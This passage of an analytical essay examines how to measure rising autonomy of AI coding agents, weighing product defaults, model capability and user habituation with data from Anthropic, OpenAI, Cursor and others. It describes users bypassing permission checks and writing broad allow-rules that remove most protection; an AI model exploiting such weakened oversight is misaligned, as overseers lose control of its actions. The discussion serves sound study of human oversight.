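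The closest published estimate for a change of this kind concerns Cursor, whose users once had to choose between Chat, Composer and Agent modes. On 19 February 2025, the company combined the three in one interface and made Agent the default (Cursor, *Agent is ready and UI refresh*, 2025). In *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work*, the May 2026 revision of his paper, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened to companies' output.

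The widely reported results date from November 2025. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), Sarkar had data on tens of thousands of developers across 1,000 organisations, but the main estimate compares 24 organisations that used Cursor with eight similar ones that didn't. The organisations using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise significantly, and the share of bug fixes fell, so the extra code wasn't obviously worse in the short run.

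Accounts differ on what the 39% refers to. *University of Chicago Study Reveals AI Agents Boost Developer Output by 39%*, a brief summary, dates the rise from when the agent became the default. Cursor's *Developer Productivity Trends from 2025* presents it as the gain for teams "using Cursor Agent". An effect of the default averages over everyone at the company, including people who ignored the agent, so the gain among those who used it would have to be larger. Sarkar probably did use the date of the default, because the summary's version is more specific and fits a comparison between whole organisations.

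If so, the design avoids much of the self-selection behind Anthropic's 25%. But it has only eight comparison organisations, so one company's unusual quarter could move the result noticeably. None of the eight was using Cursor, and firms that had already bought an AI editor may have been speeding up anyway. The February release also let the agent search the web without an explicit command, so the default wasn't the only thing that changed.

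Merged pull requests measure output, and Sarkar's figures on code acceptance don't quite measure autonomy either. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, developers accepted the agent's code 6% more often for each additional standard deviation of experience. More experienced developers may give clearer instructions, judge the results faster, or check less. The study is good evidence that a default can change how much work an organisation completes with an agent, but it doesn't show how closely anyone watched the agent.

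### Launches that follow a rise

Companies often build a feature because they can see that people want it. Suppose the share of unattended sessions rises steadily from 30% to 50% over 20 weeks, and the company launches an unattended mode halfway through, which has no effect. The share averages 35% in the first ten weeks and 45% in the last ten. A before-and-after chart would make the launch appear to have caused a ten-point increase that would have happened without it.

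An interrupted time series gives the right result in this example, since it shows no jump and no change of slope. It is less reliable when the earlier rise isn't a straight line. New habits often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If the launch comes just as the curve steepens, the fitted slope will change at the launch even if the launch had no effect. Companies are quite likely to launch at that point because demand has become obvious.

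A comparison group helps only if it was following the same trend as the group that got the launch. If the switched plans had been gaining one point a week and Enterprise only half a point, a launch with no effect would appear to add five points in ten weeks. A simple check is to plot the gap between the groups for each week before the launch. If the gap was already widening, the groups were on different trends. A steady gap is reassuring, but it can't rule out a new difference that began at the same time as the launch.

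Anthropic made auto mode the default partly in response to what users were already doing. They were approving nearly everything, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and more users were loosening their permission rules every month. Some of the people who moved to auto mode on 14 August would have stopped approving each action by autumn anyway, but once they have switched, nobody can observe when that would have happened. A product decision with a known date can therefore hide drift that started before it and would have continued without it.

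Changes that are later reversed are more informative, because a background trend is unlikely to reverse on the same dates. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* uses the suspension and return of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in the early summer of 2026. In the affected group, 82% of pull requests named Fable 5 before the suspension, fewer than 1% during it, and about 30% after the model returned. The share of these developers' pull requests that they merged barely changed throughout. This result is hard to interpret because they were already merging almost all of their pull requests, so the rate had little room to rise. An autonomy indicator has the same limitation in a company where nearly every session is already unattended.

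### Holdback groups and staged rollouts

Random assignment deals with both self-selection and earlier trends. One way to do this is with a holdback group, a randomly chosen set of users who don't receive a change and are used for comparison. Anthropic could have left a random 5% of eligible accounts on manual approval when it switched the rest to auto mode. Both groups would contain similar proportions of enthusiasts, hobbyists and people with a deadline, and a new model would reach both on the same day. Anthropic didn't mention a holdback group in its announcement.

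Employers have run experiments like this on AI tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, each of which gave a random subset of its developers a coding assistant. Those developers completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, so even with 4,867 developers the true effect could plausibly lie between about 6% and 46%. The estimate is imprecise because output varies a great deal between developers. An experiment that measures a setting, such as manual or automatic approval, should be more precise because the setting is much less noisy and a popular product has far more users.

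People in a holdback group could still turn auto mode on themselves, which makes the two groups more alike. The random assignment is still useful if the analyst compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other. For example, if 70% of the switched group end up in auto mode, against 30% of the holdback group, the default changed the mode for about 40% of users. If the switched group also ships 4% more pull requests, and the default affected output only by putting people in auto mode, the effect on those users was roughly 4% ÷ 0.4, or 10%. A company that compared auto mode users with everybody else could find a 25% difference in the same data.

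Taking away something that people value is harder. In a study by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. Some were less likely to finish the tasks where AI was not allowed, and one finished none of them. Others hesitated to take part. METR concluded that its central estimate was probably a poor guide to the real effect on productivity. A holdback on a default should meet less resistance, because people can change the setting with a keystroke.

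A holdback group also raises an ethical objection. By Anthropic's own evidence, manual approval lets through many more dangerous commands than auto mode, so the group would be exposed to a risk the company knows how to reduce. A staged rollout shortens that exposure. The company randomly assigns each account to one of, say, four equal groups and switches one group each week. If the default matters, measured autonomy should jump in each group the week it switches, whereas a new model would raise it in all four at once. Anthropic released auto mode in stages, but by plan rather than at random, so the early and late groups differed from the start.

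A four-week rollout can't measure the default's effect on habits that take six months to form, because by then everyone has the new default. A small holdback group that keeps the old default for longer makes this measurement possible and also shows drift directly. If unattended sessions keep rising in the holdback group, the new default can't be the main reason for the rise in that group.

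## More capable models

A new model can raise autonomy even if the company changes no settings and users watch as closely as before, most simply by making fewer mistakes that a person has to correct. Suppose each action has a 5% chance of going wrong in a way that needs the user's help. On a long job, the agent averages about 20 actions between interventions, and it finishes a 30-action job unaided 21% of the time. If a new model halves the error rate, those figures rise to about 40 actions and 47%.

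Anthropic's figures on its own staff fit this pattern. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The model may not explain all of the improvement, because the staff also had four more months of practice and the product was changing daily. Claude also judged which sessions succeeded.

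Users respond to a better model by giving it harder work. Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimated value of the average session, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%. The value rose by about 43% for sessions building software and 32% for sessions fixing it, so the shift away from fixing can't explain the whole increase. However, the price estimates are coarse, and new users may have brought more valuable work.

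A better model makes fewer errors, but harder work brings some of them back. Interventions per session may then hardly change, even though the agent is doing much larger jobs.

A better model can also lower an indicator. In the example above, if each action takes ten seconds, the older model works for 200 seconds between interventions. The newer model takes twice as many actions, but if it is also twice as fast, it still works for 200 seconds. If it is three times as fast, it works for 133 seconds, so turn duration falls even though the agent does twice as much between interventions.

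Harder tasks can also shorten turns, because the model has more reasons to stop and ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35% of the times Claude stops itself, it does so to offer the user a choice between approaches. A model that is better than its predecessor at recognising its own uncertainty might therefore take shorter turns.

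### Anthropic's turn-duration series

The best-known data on unattended work come from Anthropic's February 2026 study. In interactive Claude Code sessions, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable, so the rise affected roughly one turn in a hundred at most.

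Anthropic would expect a stable median in a fast-growing product, because newcomers give Claude less freedom. So established users' ordinary turns could have been getting longer while newcomers' short ones held the median down. Plotting the two groups separately would show whether this happened, but Anthropic published only the combined figure.

After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic's main explanations are that the user base doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returning from holiday moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks. The doubling could have a large effect on this indicator. Suppose newcomers send half of all turns and none of their turns is very long. Even if established users changed nothing, the 99.9th percentile of turn duration would fall to what was previously the 99.8th percentile.

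Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, interprets the end of the same chart differently, as a dip while the user base doubled and then a rebound when Anthropic released the model Opus 4.6. If that is right, at least one change in the series coincided with a release. But the chart ends in February, too soon to tell whether the rebound lasted.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have continued the series. Wilmers and colleagues found six agent hours for every employee hour, but that ratio can't extend the series because agents working in parallel can produce it without any long turns.

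The closest later data from outside Anthropic are in Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses records from companies that track their engineering work with Jellyfish's software. In spring 2026, the median Claude Code session lasted one minute, and the 99.9th percentile lasted 94 minutes. This doesn't show that the longest turns had doubled since January, because Jellyfish's figure covers only companies, measures sessions rather than turns, and includes idle time. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. Slow tests could also lengthen turns in Anthropic's data, which are measured in clock time too.

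### What a smooth rise can show

Anthropic's measure of autonomy rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argued that if autonomy depended purely on capability, the measure should jump sharply at each launch. It concluded that several factors probably contributed, including growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

The assumption that a better model produces a sharp jump in the total is weak, because gradual adoption can spread the gain over time. Suppose each release adds ten minutes to the longest turns of the people who adopt it, and users adopt it evenly over the 30 days until the next release. The average across users then climbs by a third of a minute a day without a jump, even though new models cause the entire rise. Anthropic's line climbed more slowly, by a little over 20 minutes in about 100 days, or 0.2 minutes a day. A gain of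 six minutes per monthly release would be enough to produce that rate.

Anthropic also plotted a seven-day average, which smooths the line further, though this matters less than gradual adoption. If every user switched overnight and gained ten minutes, the average would spread the jump over a week, but the line would still climb by 1.4 minutes a day, which is seven times the usual slope and easy to see on the chart.

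How quickly the few users with the longest turns adopt a new model is therefore crucial for this indicator. They are probably enthusiasts who try a new model in its first days. If so, the 99.9th percentile should change sooner after a release than the average user's behavior does, and the absence of steps is better evidence against a large immediate effect than the example suggests.

A delayed effect is harder to rule out. If users take weeks to start giving a better model harder tasks, as Cursor's did, a release could lengthen turns considerably without causing a jump on its launch date. Frequent product updates can smooth out any jumps that remain. Anthropic's modest conclusion that capability isn't the only cause is very plausible for other reasons, but the smoothness of the line is weak evidence of how large a part capability played.

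Analysts can recover the hidden steps by aligning users' data on the day each first used the new model, instead of by calendar date. In the example, every adopter's longest turns jump by ten minutes on that day. If trust were the cause, the longest turns would keep rising gradually, with no jump that day. As with auto mode, though, some people may switch because they have a large project to start.

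Jellyfish Research plotted each model separately. The 99.9th percentile turn on Opus 4.6 stayed at roughly 70 to 100 minutes. On Opus 4.7, it started lower, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 minutes by late April. Jellyfish concludes that new models let agents run longer, and that users explore a new model until long runs become consistent.

The spike suggests that a release can have a sizeable effect that a combined line would obscure. But Opus 4.7 settled within its predecessor's range, so these data are weak evidence for a lasting increase in duration. The early adopters may have been the heaviest users, and some were presumably testing the new model on unusually long jobs. Opus 4.7 may also have been doing harder work in the same 90 minutes, which duration doesn't measure.

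### Time horizons and permitted autonomy

Capability tests often give results in hours, which are easy to confuse with turn durations. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes METR's 50% time horizon as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours, but it may finish such a task in 20 minutes.

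Anthropic presented a horizon of nearly five hours for its model Opus 4.5 alongside a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes. It warned that the two figures aren't directly comparable, and in a footnote it declined to draw conclusions from comparing them. Yet it also wrote that together they suggest users give models less freedom than the models can handle, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. The two figures don't support this, because the horizon is measured in human working time, and a model might well do five hours of human work in a 42-minute turn.

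Anthropic's other evidence for an overhang is that its own staff intervened less while Claude succeeded more. That is reassuring about the work they delegated, but Anthropic was releasing new models during this period, so staff could have been giving Claude more freedom about as fast as its capability grew. Direct evidence of an overhang would be an unchanged model doing just as well when given more freedom on the same kinds of task.

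Allowing a model much less autonomy than it shows in tests can also be sensible. Someone who needs a job done correctly 95% of the time should delegate much shorter tasks than those a model completes half the time. Anthropic also notes that METR's tests involve no human interaction and no real-world consequences.

METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. An agent running on such a model still stops at its first action if the user's settings require approval for every action.

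Turns also need not lengthen at a fixed rate as horizons grow. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily for longer ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

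### The same model in different products

If capability determined autonomy, the same model would work about as independently in every product. The June edition of the Economic Index allows a partial test. Model choice is an obvious possible explanation for Claude Code's 0.37-point lead in autonomy over chat and Cowork, since Opus, Anthropic's more capable line at the time, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations.

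Anthropic still found a gap of 0.26 points among Sonnet conversations, so different models seem to account for the other 0.11, or about 30% of the total gap. This split is approximate because the gap among Opus conversations could be larger or smaller. People may also pick Sonnet for routine jobs in Claude Code, whereas many chat users would get it without choosing. Differences in what people make must also explain part of the 0.26. If they explain a third of it, as they do in the full sample, about 0.17 points remain for people delegating more when they make the same output with the same family of models.

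Claude Code users and chat users are still different people. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the same users across two products from Perplexity, an AI search company. Search answers questions, while Computer is an agent that carries out whole tasks. The study matched sessions in which the same user gave each product a nearly identical request. Computer worked on its own for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search.

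The sample contains 10,000 such pairs from 8,357 people, according to PPC Land, which considers the design sound but points out that Perplexity has an interest in the result. In a newsletter article also called *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang reports that the agent, Computer, paused for approval or clarification in 38% of sessions, compared with 0.8% for Search. Users stopped the two products at almost the same rate, in 3.7% and 3.4% of sessions. Computer also did far more work unattended, so an autonomy indicator based on pauses would rank the two products in the opposite order from one based on unattended work.

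The comparison keeps the user and the opening request the same, but not the model. Fortune (2026) reported at Computer's launch that Computer routes parts of a task to 19 different models, with Claude Opus 4.6 coordinating the work. Stronger models could explain some of the difference between 26 minutes and 33 seconds, but probably not most of it, because Search isn't designed to carry out long tasks. People can also want different things from the same request. Someone might type it into Search for a quick overview, find the answer inadequate, and paste the same words into Computer to get a finished report.

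Both comparisons show that the choice of product can greatly affect autonomy at a single point in time. They are weaker evidence about why autonomy rises over time. For example, Claude Code's design could keep its autonomy consistently above chat's, even if better models caused every increase within Claude Code.

### Longer tasks in Codex

OpenAI's Codex study follows one product over time, and its evidence on task length is stronger than its headline figure suggests. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users with at least one eight-hour request rose from 2.1% to 25.6%, and the share with a request of one hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

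Comparing the two rises shows whether a higher volume of requests could explain them. If each user sends n requests a month, and each request has a chance p of exceeding the threshold, then:

share of users with at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p had not changed, users would have had to send about 2.8 times as many requests to produce the rise at one hour and about 14 times as many to produce the rise at eight hours, so no single increase in volume fits both. The formula wrongly treats all users as alike, but the two multiples are so far apart that the requests very probably became longer.

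The estimates of human time are rough. Johnston and colleagues used a small model, GPT-5 mini, to read requests from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners allowed OpenAI to train on their data. To check the model, they had it estimate how long people would take to solve 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. This shows that the model can tell easy puzzles from hard ones, but not that it can tell a six-hour software project from a ten-hour one. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), calls the thresholds directional rather than exact.

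OpenAI attributes the trend to Codex's growing ability to work independently for long periods. Johnston and colleagues also mention users' growing experience, but their data don't separate the two explanations or rule out a change in the user base. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June, while OpenAI launched desktop apps and opened Codex to people on its free plan.

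If OpenAI is right, it has foreseen further rises of this kind, so they would not be unplanned drift. The company could still be surprised by the size of the rises, or by users checking less as tasks get longer.

The study's main argument against a pure capability explanation rests on differences between groups of users.

| June 2026 | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
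| Used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of AI output (in tokens) | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Recent growth in daily runtime, 99th percentile | about 50% | about 25% | nearly 88% |

The first two rows cover people who use ChatGPT or Codex. Tokens are the small units of text that models read and write. Johnston and colleagues conclude that adoption depends on context as well as capability, including access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for review. They argue that if adoption depended only on capability, use would be similar wherever the same model is available.

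Context surely matters, but the argument has a gap, because people with the same model may have very different work to give it. A teacher who writes two letters a week and an engineer who maintains a large program would use Codex differently even if both had perfect access and training. Access isn't equal either, since OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and may get new models before the public does.

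A difference in an indicator's level between groups doesn't show why it rose within them. Suppose employees at one firm run agents for 10 hours a week and those at another for 40. A new model raises both figures by half, to 15 and 60. The firms still differ widely because of context, but the more capable model caused the whole increase.

The order in which departments at OpenAI adopted Codex is better evidence. Engineers had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex by January 2026, when legal and recruiting staff barely used it. Legal and recruiting reached about 20% in early April and 75% within a month. The departments presumably had the same models, so a release that made Codex better for everyone can't by itself explain why they moved months apart.

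The late rush coincided with an internal campaign that included training sessions, so a management decision is a strong candidate explanation. Improved capability could also have contributed if Codex became good enough for legal work only in the spring. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI could check whether lawyers at outside firms that had the same model but no campaign made a similar jump that month.

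### Customers who keep an older model

Some customers pin their model, meaning they keep using a fixed version after newer ones appear. Businesses do this so that software they have already tested keeps behaving the same way. If an autonomy indicator rises among these customers, a newer model can't be the direct cause.

Suppose actions per prompt rise from 10 to 12 among customers who stay on a pinned model, and from 10 to 16 among customers who move to a new one. Something other than the new model caused the first group's increase of two. If the second group would also have risen by two without the new model, the new model added about four.

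Customers who stay on an old model are unusual, which weakens this approach. Many run a settled process and don't want to change anything, including how much freedom the agent has. If autonomy stays flat in this group, users elsewhere may still be giving their agents more freedom. A rise is more informative because these customers are the least likely to be experimenting.

The group also changes as people leave it. For example, an old model might have 100 customers, of whom 80 average 8 actions per prompt and 20 average 18, for an overall average of 10. If the 20 heavy users upgrade, the average drops to 8 even though the remaining customers behave as before. Following only customers who stay for the whole period avoids this problem but makes the sample even more unusual.

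Customers can also split their work, sending difficult jobs to the new model and leaving routine ones with the old. This may have happened in Jellyfish Research's data, where the longest turns on Opus 4.6 held steady. If the most ambitious jobs were moving to Opus 4.7, turns on the older model should have become shorter, so autonomy could have risen among the jobs that remained. The steady turn lengths therefore don't establish that autonomy stays flat when the model stays the same.

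Pinning the model doesn't keep the rest of the product fixed. In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained for weeks about worse results. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes Anthropic's explanation that the cause was three faults in the scaffold, not the models. One fault came from a change on 26 March that was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made the clearing repeat on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. A fault like this could easily change how many actions Claude takes or how often users interrupt, even for someone who had used the same model throughout. The test therefore also needs a fixed version of the scaffold, which is easier to arrange for customers who built their own.

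A developer can avoid relying on unusual customers by replaying old jobs. The developer samples past requests, restores the files as they were, and runs each request with the old and new models in the same scaffold. If the new model takes 14 actions before stopping where the old one took 10, the extra four come from the model. Replays leave out the users, who might have interrupted the new model at the sixth action or given it a harder job. If actions per prompt have risen by ten in live use, the remaining six must come from something other than the model's behaviour on the old requests, such as harder tasks, product changes or looser supervision.

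## Users who supervise less as they gain experience

Autonomy can rise because users supervise less, even if the model and the product don't change. Someone who approves every command in their first week with a coding agent may let most commands run without approval by their tenth. The agent then works longer before anyone checks it, and the developer sees longer turns in its usage data, much as it would after releasing a better model.

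### Why people check less

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. The true shares are probably higher, since people may not notice or admit that they have stopped reading the requests.

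One reason users supervise less is that they learn how an agent behaves. Some interviewees became more willing to grant permissions as they got to know a particular agent or model. Checking less is reasonable if checks rarely find problems, at least while the agent stays as reliable as it was. Another reason is fatigue, which lowers attention however reliable the agent has been. One interviewee called reading each request exhausting, and another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

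Users can't easily tell whether they have become more selective or just less attentive. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which sounds like selective attention by people who know the risks. But Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, so people may intend to stay alert to such requests and still miss them.

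People also copy each other. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. An engineer's odds of trying GitHub's command-line agent were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the colleagues who shared their manager's manager had recently used it than if none had. This finding is about which tool people choose, not which permissions they give it, but settings could spread the same way. A newcomer who copies a colleague's settings starts with permissions that the colleague took months to grant, so autonomy can rise faster than any one person's trust in the tool.

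Standing permissions make these changes last. A user who clicks "don't ask again" once, perhaps in a hurry, waives every later request of that kind until they change the setting. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

### Anthropic's experience curves

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic plotted auto-approval and interruptions against the number of Claude Code sessions each user had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

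Anthropic interprets the two curves as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action beforehand to letting Claude run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The agent has more autonomy because it does more before anyone checks, but a person is still monitoring it. A similar pattern appeared in API traffic, where a person seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step is less practical on a long task, and experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks, though Anthropic can't measure experience in that traffic.

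The same numbers also fit a real loss of oversight. Suppose a newcomer's turns contain 5 actions each and an experienced user's contain 10. If the newcomer interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user interrupts 9%, the newcomer interrupts once per 100 actions and the experienced user 0.9 times. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often per turn but slightly less often per action.

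Auto-approve also removes the chance to refuse a prompt. In Anthropic's August figures, users refused 3% of prompts. At that rate, a turn with five prompts has about a 14% chance of containing at least one refusal, if refusals are independent. A rise of four percentage points in interruptions would replace less than a third of those refusals, if Anthropic doesn't already count refusals as interruptions.

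The two curves also don't show that the same people auto-approve and interrupt. Even among the most experienced users, more than half of sessions may still involve some manual approval, and the extra interruptions could come mostly from those sessions. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Comparing interruption rates with and without auto-approve, on tasks of similar difficulty, would test Anthropic's interpretation much better.

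### Outside data on interruptions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, and this rate was stable over eight months. Over the same period, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%.

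The stable rate is some evidence that users in general aren't stepping in more often. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's curve, because newcomers with low interruption rates could have offset a rise among experienced users. The developers are also early adopters who don't mind strangers reading their sessions.

Baumann and colleagues also found that interruptions are a small part of how people correct agents. For about 46% of prompts, users rejected the result, corrected it or reported a failure after the agent had finished. The rate was about the same when the agent wrote nearly all the code. So people who let an agent run may still check its work afterwards, which neither of Anthropic's curves measures. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished.

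Jellyfish Research measured supervision as the share of a turn's time in which the user is active. That share was 30% or less in 83% of the longest turns (the top 0.1%), but in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length. Part of this difference arises because one minute of activity takes up half of a two-minute turn but under 2% of an hour-long one. Jellyfish didn't split the figures by experience and can't distinguish an interruption from a user adding information, so its data can't be used to confirm or contradict Anthropic's curves.

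### Approvals and standing permissions by mid-2026

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans Claude proposed. Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow-rule for the shell, a setting that lets Claude run certain commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had ever bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

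A careful user would approve 97 out of 100 requests if 97 were harmless and useful, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The higher rejection rate for plans is more suggestive of carelessness, since it shows that users push back when a question engages them. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas at a prompt they decide only whether one step may go ahead.

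Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval figure of 93%. If that is comparable to the later 97%, refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the model may have improved and made fewer requests worth refusing. The group of people who see prompts has also changed, because anyone who bypasses the checks no longer contributes approvals or refusals.

The growth in allow-rules needs similar care because the measure is cumulative. A user who has written a rule counts toward the share for as long as they stay active. When about half of users have no rule, a rise of one percentage point a week means that roughly 2% of that half write their first rule each week, ignoring users who join or leave. If that rate stayed constant, half of any group of new users would have a rule after about eight months. The share can therefore climb for months even if users at a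 given stage are no more trusting than earlier users were at the same stage.

### How far Anthropic planned the rise

Anthropic built the allow-rules, the bypass and the "don't ask again" button, so it clearly meant to let people reduce prompts. That doesn't show that it expected a quarter of sessions to start without checks. In March 2026, Anthropic described the default of asking each time as "purposefully conservative". The command that bypasses checks has "dangerously" in its name, so Anthropic probably didn't want most people to use it.

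A user can write a narrow allow-rule, such as one that lets Claude run a project's tests. But many of the rules Anthropic found cover an interpreter, a program that executes whatever code it receives. Someone who lets Claude run any Python command has in effect let it run anything. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow every shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules. If both are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removes most of the protection. Auto mode, Anthropic's response to these habits, ignores such rules while it is on, which suggests that the company didn't want them to have this effect.

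So part of the rise may well have been unplanned drift, in which a feature for making exceptions became a general waiver. Knowing what Anthropic expected when it introduced the rules would settle the question, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published that. The argument also applies only to the early part of the rise, before Anthropic had measured the trend.

### Experience, calendar time and joining date

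Even a clear rise with experience may not be due to experience. As people spend longer with a product, the date also moves on, bringing better models and changing habits at work. And people who have been there longest joined earlier than everyone else, so they may always have been different. Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem. For a product, age is time since joining, period is today's date and cohort is the joining date:

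time since joining = today's date − joining date

Suppose an analyst models the auto-approve share as a sum of straight-line effects:

share = m + αa + πp + γc, where a = p − c

Here a is time since joining, p is today's date, c is the joining date and m is a constant. Because a − p + c is always zero, the analyst can add any number k to α and γ and subtract it from π without changing any predicted share. The analyst therefore can't use the data to choose between these versions.

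The invented figures below show the auto-approve share for three groups of users.

| Joined | Share in January | Share in February | Share in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 22% | 24% |
| February | | 20% | 22% |
| March | | | 20% |

Perhaps each month of experience adds two points and nothing else matters. Or perhaps experience has no effect, better models add two points a month for everyone, and each month's newcomers are naturally two points more cautious than the previous month's. The second explanation is plausible because enthusiasts tend to join first. Both explanations fit every cell in the table exactly, and a table covering ten years could have the same ambiguity.

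We still know the sum of the experience and calendar effects, because each group's share rises by two points a month. If evidence from elsewhere showed that calendar time adds between zero and half a point a month, experience would have to add between 1.5 and two. The problem affects only the straight-line parts of these effects. A jump in every group in the same month points to something that happened that month, while a levelling-off in each group's fourth month, whenever it joined, points to experience.

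Anthropic plotted its curves against sessions, not months. Unlike months of use, a user's session count can't be calculated from the join date and the current date, since of two people who joined on the same day, one can have completed 50 sessions and the other 750. But the comparison then relies on differences in how heavily people use Claude Code, and heavy users are likely to differ from light ones in other ways.

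The dates make this worse, because the curves cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Reaching 750 sessions in that time takes about five a day, including weekends. The curves also mix experience with calendar time. People had their first sessions throughout the period but could reach their 750th only after weeks or months of heavy use, when newer models were more likely to be available.

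### Who reaches 750 sessions

Survivorship alone could produce the auto-approve curve, without any user coming to trust the tool more. For example, 1,000 new users might include 800 casual users who auto-approve 15% of their sessions and 200 committed users who auto-approve 40%, with neither group ever changing its rate. The average over their first few sessions is 20%. If the casual users gradually give up, so that only the committed ones remain by session 750, the average rises smoothly to 40%, much as Anthropic's curve does.

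A gradual rise in autonomy is weak evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that trust builds steadily, because people also drop out gradually. In the Microsoft data, the engineers who stayed weren't a random sample. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted an engineer as retained after using the tool on at least 5 of the first 14 days. Engineers who had opened the most pull requests before the rollout were more likely to stay, while those who had already used Copilot in their code editor were less likely to.

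Survivorship seems unlikely to explain Anthropic's whole curve, since so many practitioners report becoming less careful. But the curve doesn't show how much of the rise comes from individual users changing their behavior.

### What following the same users would settle

Anthropic could address this by comparing users with their own earlier behaviour, looking at the first 50 sessions of everyone who reached 750. If these users auto-approved 40% of sessions from the beginning, the curve reflects which users stayed. If they started at 20%, their behaviour changed as they gained experience.

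The cause of the change would still be uncertain, because each person's experience increases as calendar time passes. The result also would not apply to people who stopped using the product, who might have stayed cautious however long they had continued.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by coding agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last. Dropouts can't explain these changes, because the same people appear in the earlier and later reviews.

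Reviewers accumulate reviews at different rates, so Yu and colleagues could estimate the effects of experience and date separately. Approvals increased with experience for 65% of the reviewers in this analysis, but with date for only 46%. This evidence is fairly weak because half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, and each person's experience increases with time. A comparison with human-written pull requests in the same projects is more persuasive. Approval of those fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming lenient about everything.

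However, the agents' code may have improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this but lean towards habituation, arguing that reviewers with justified trust would approve more without inspecting less. Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less inspection, because better code gives even a careful reviewer less to comment on. The pull requests stayed about the same size, but size is weak evidence of quality.

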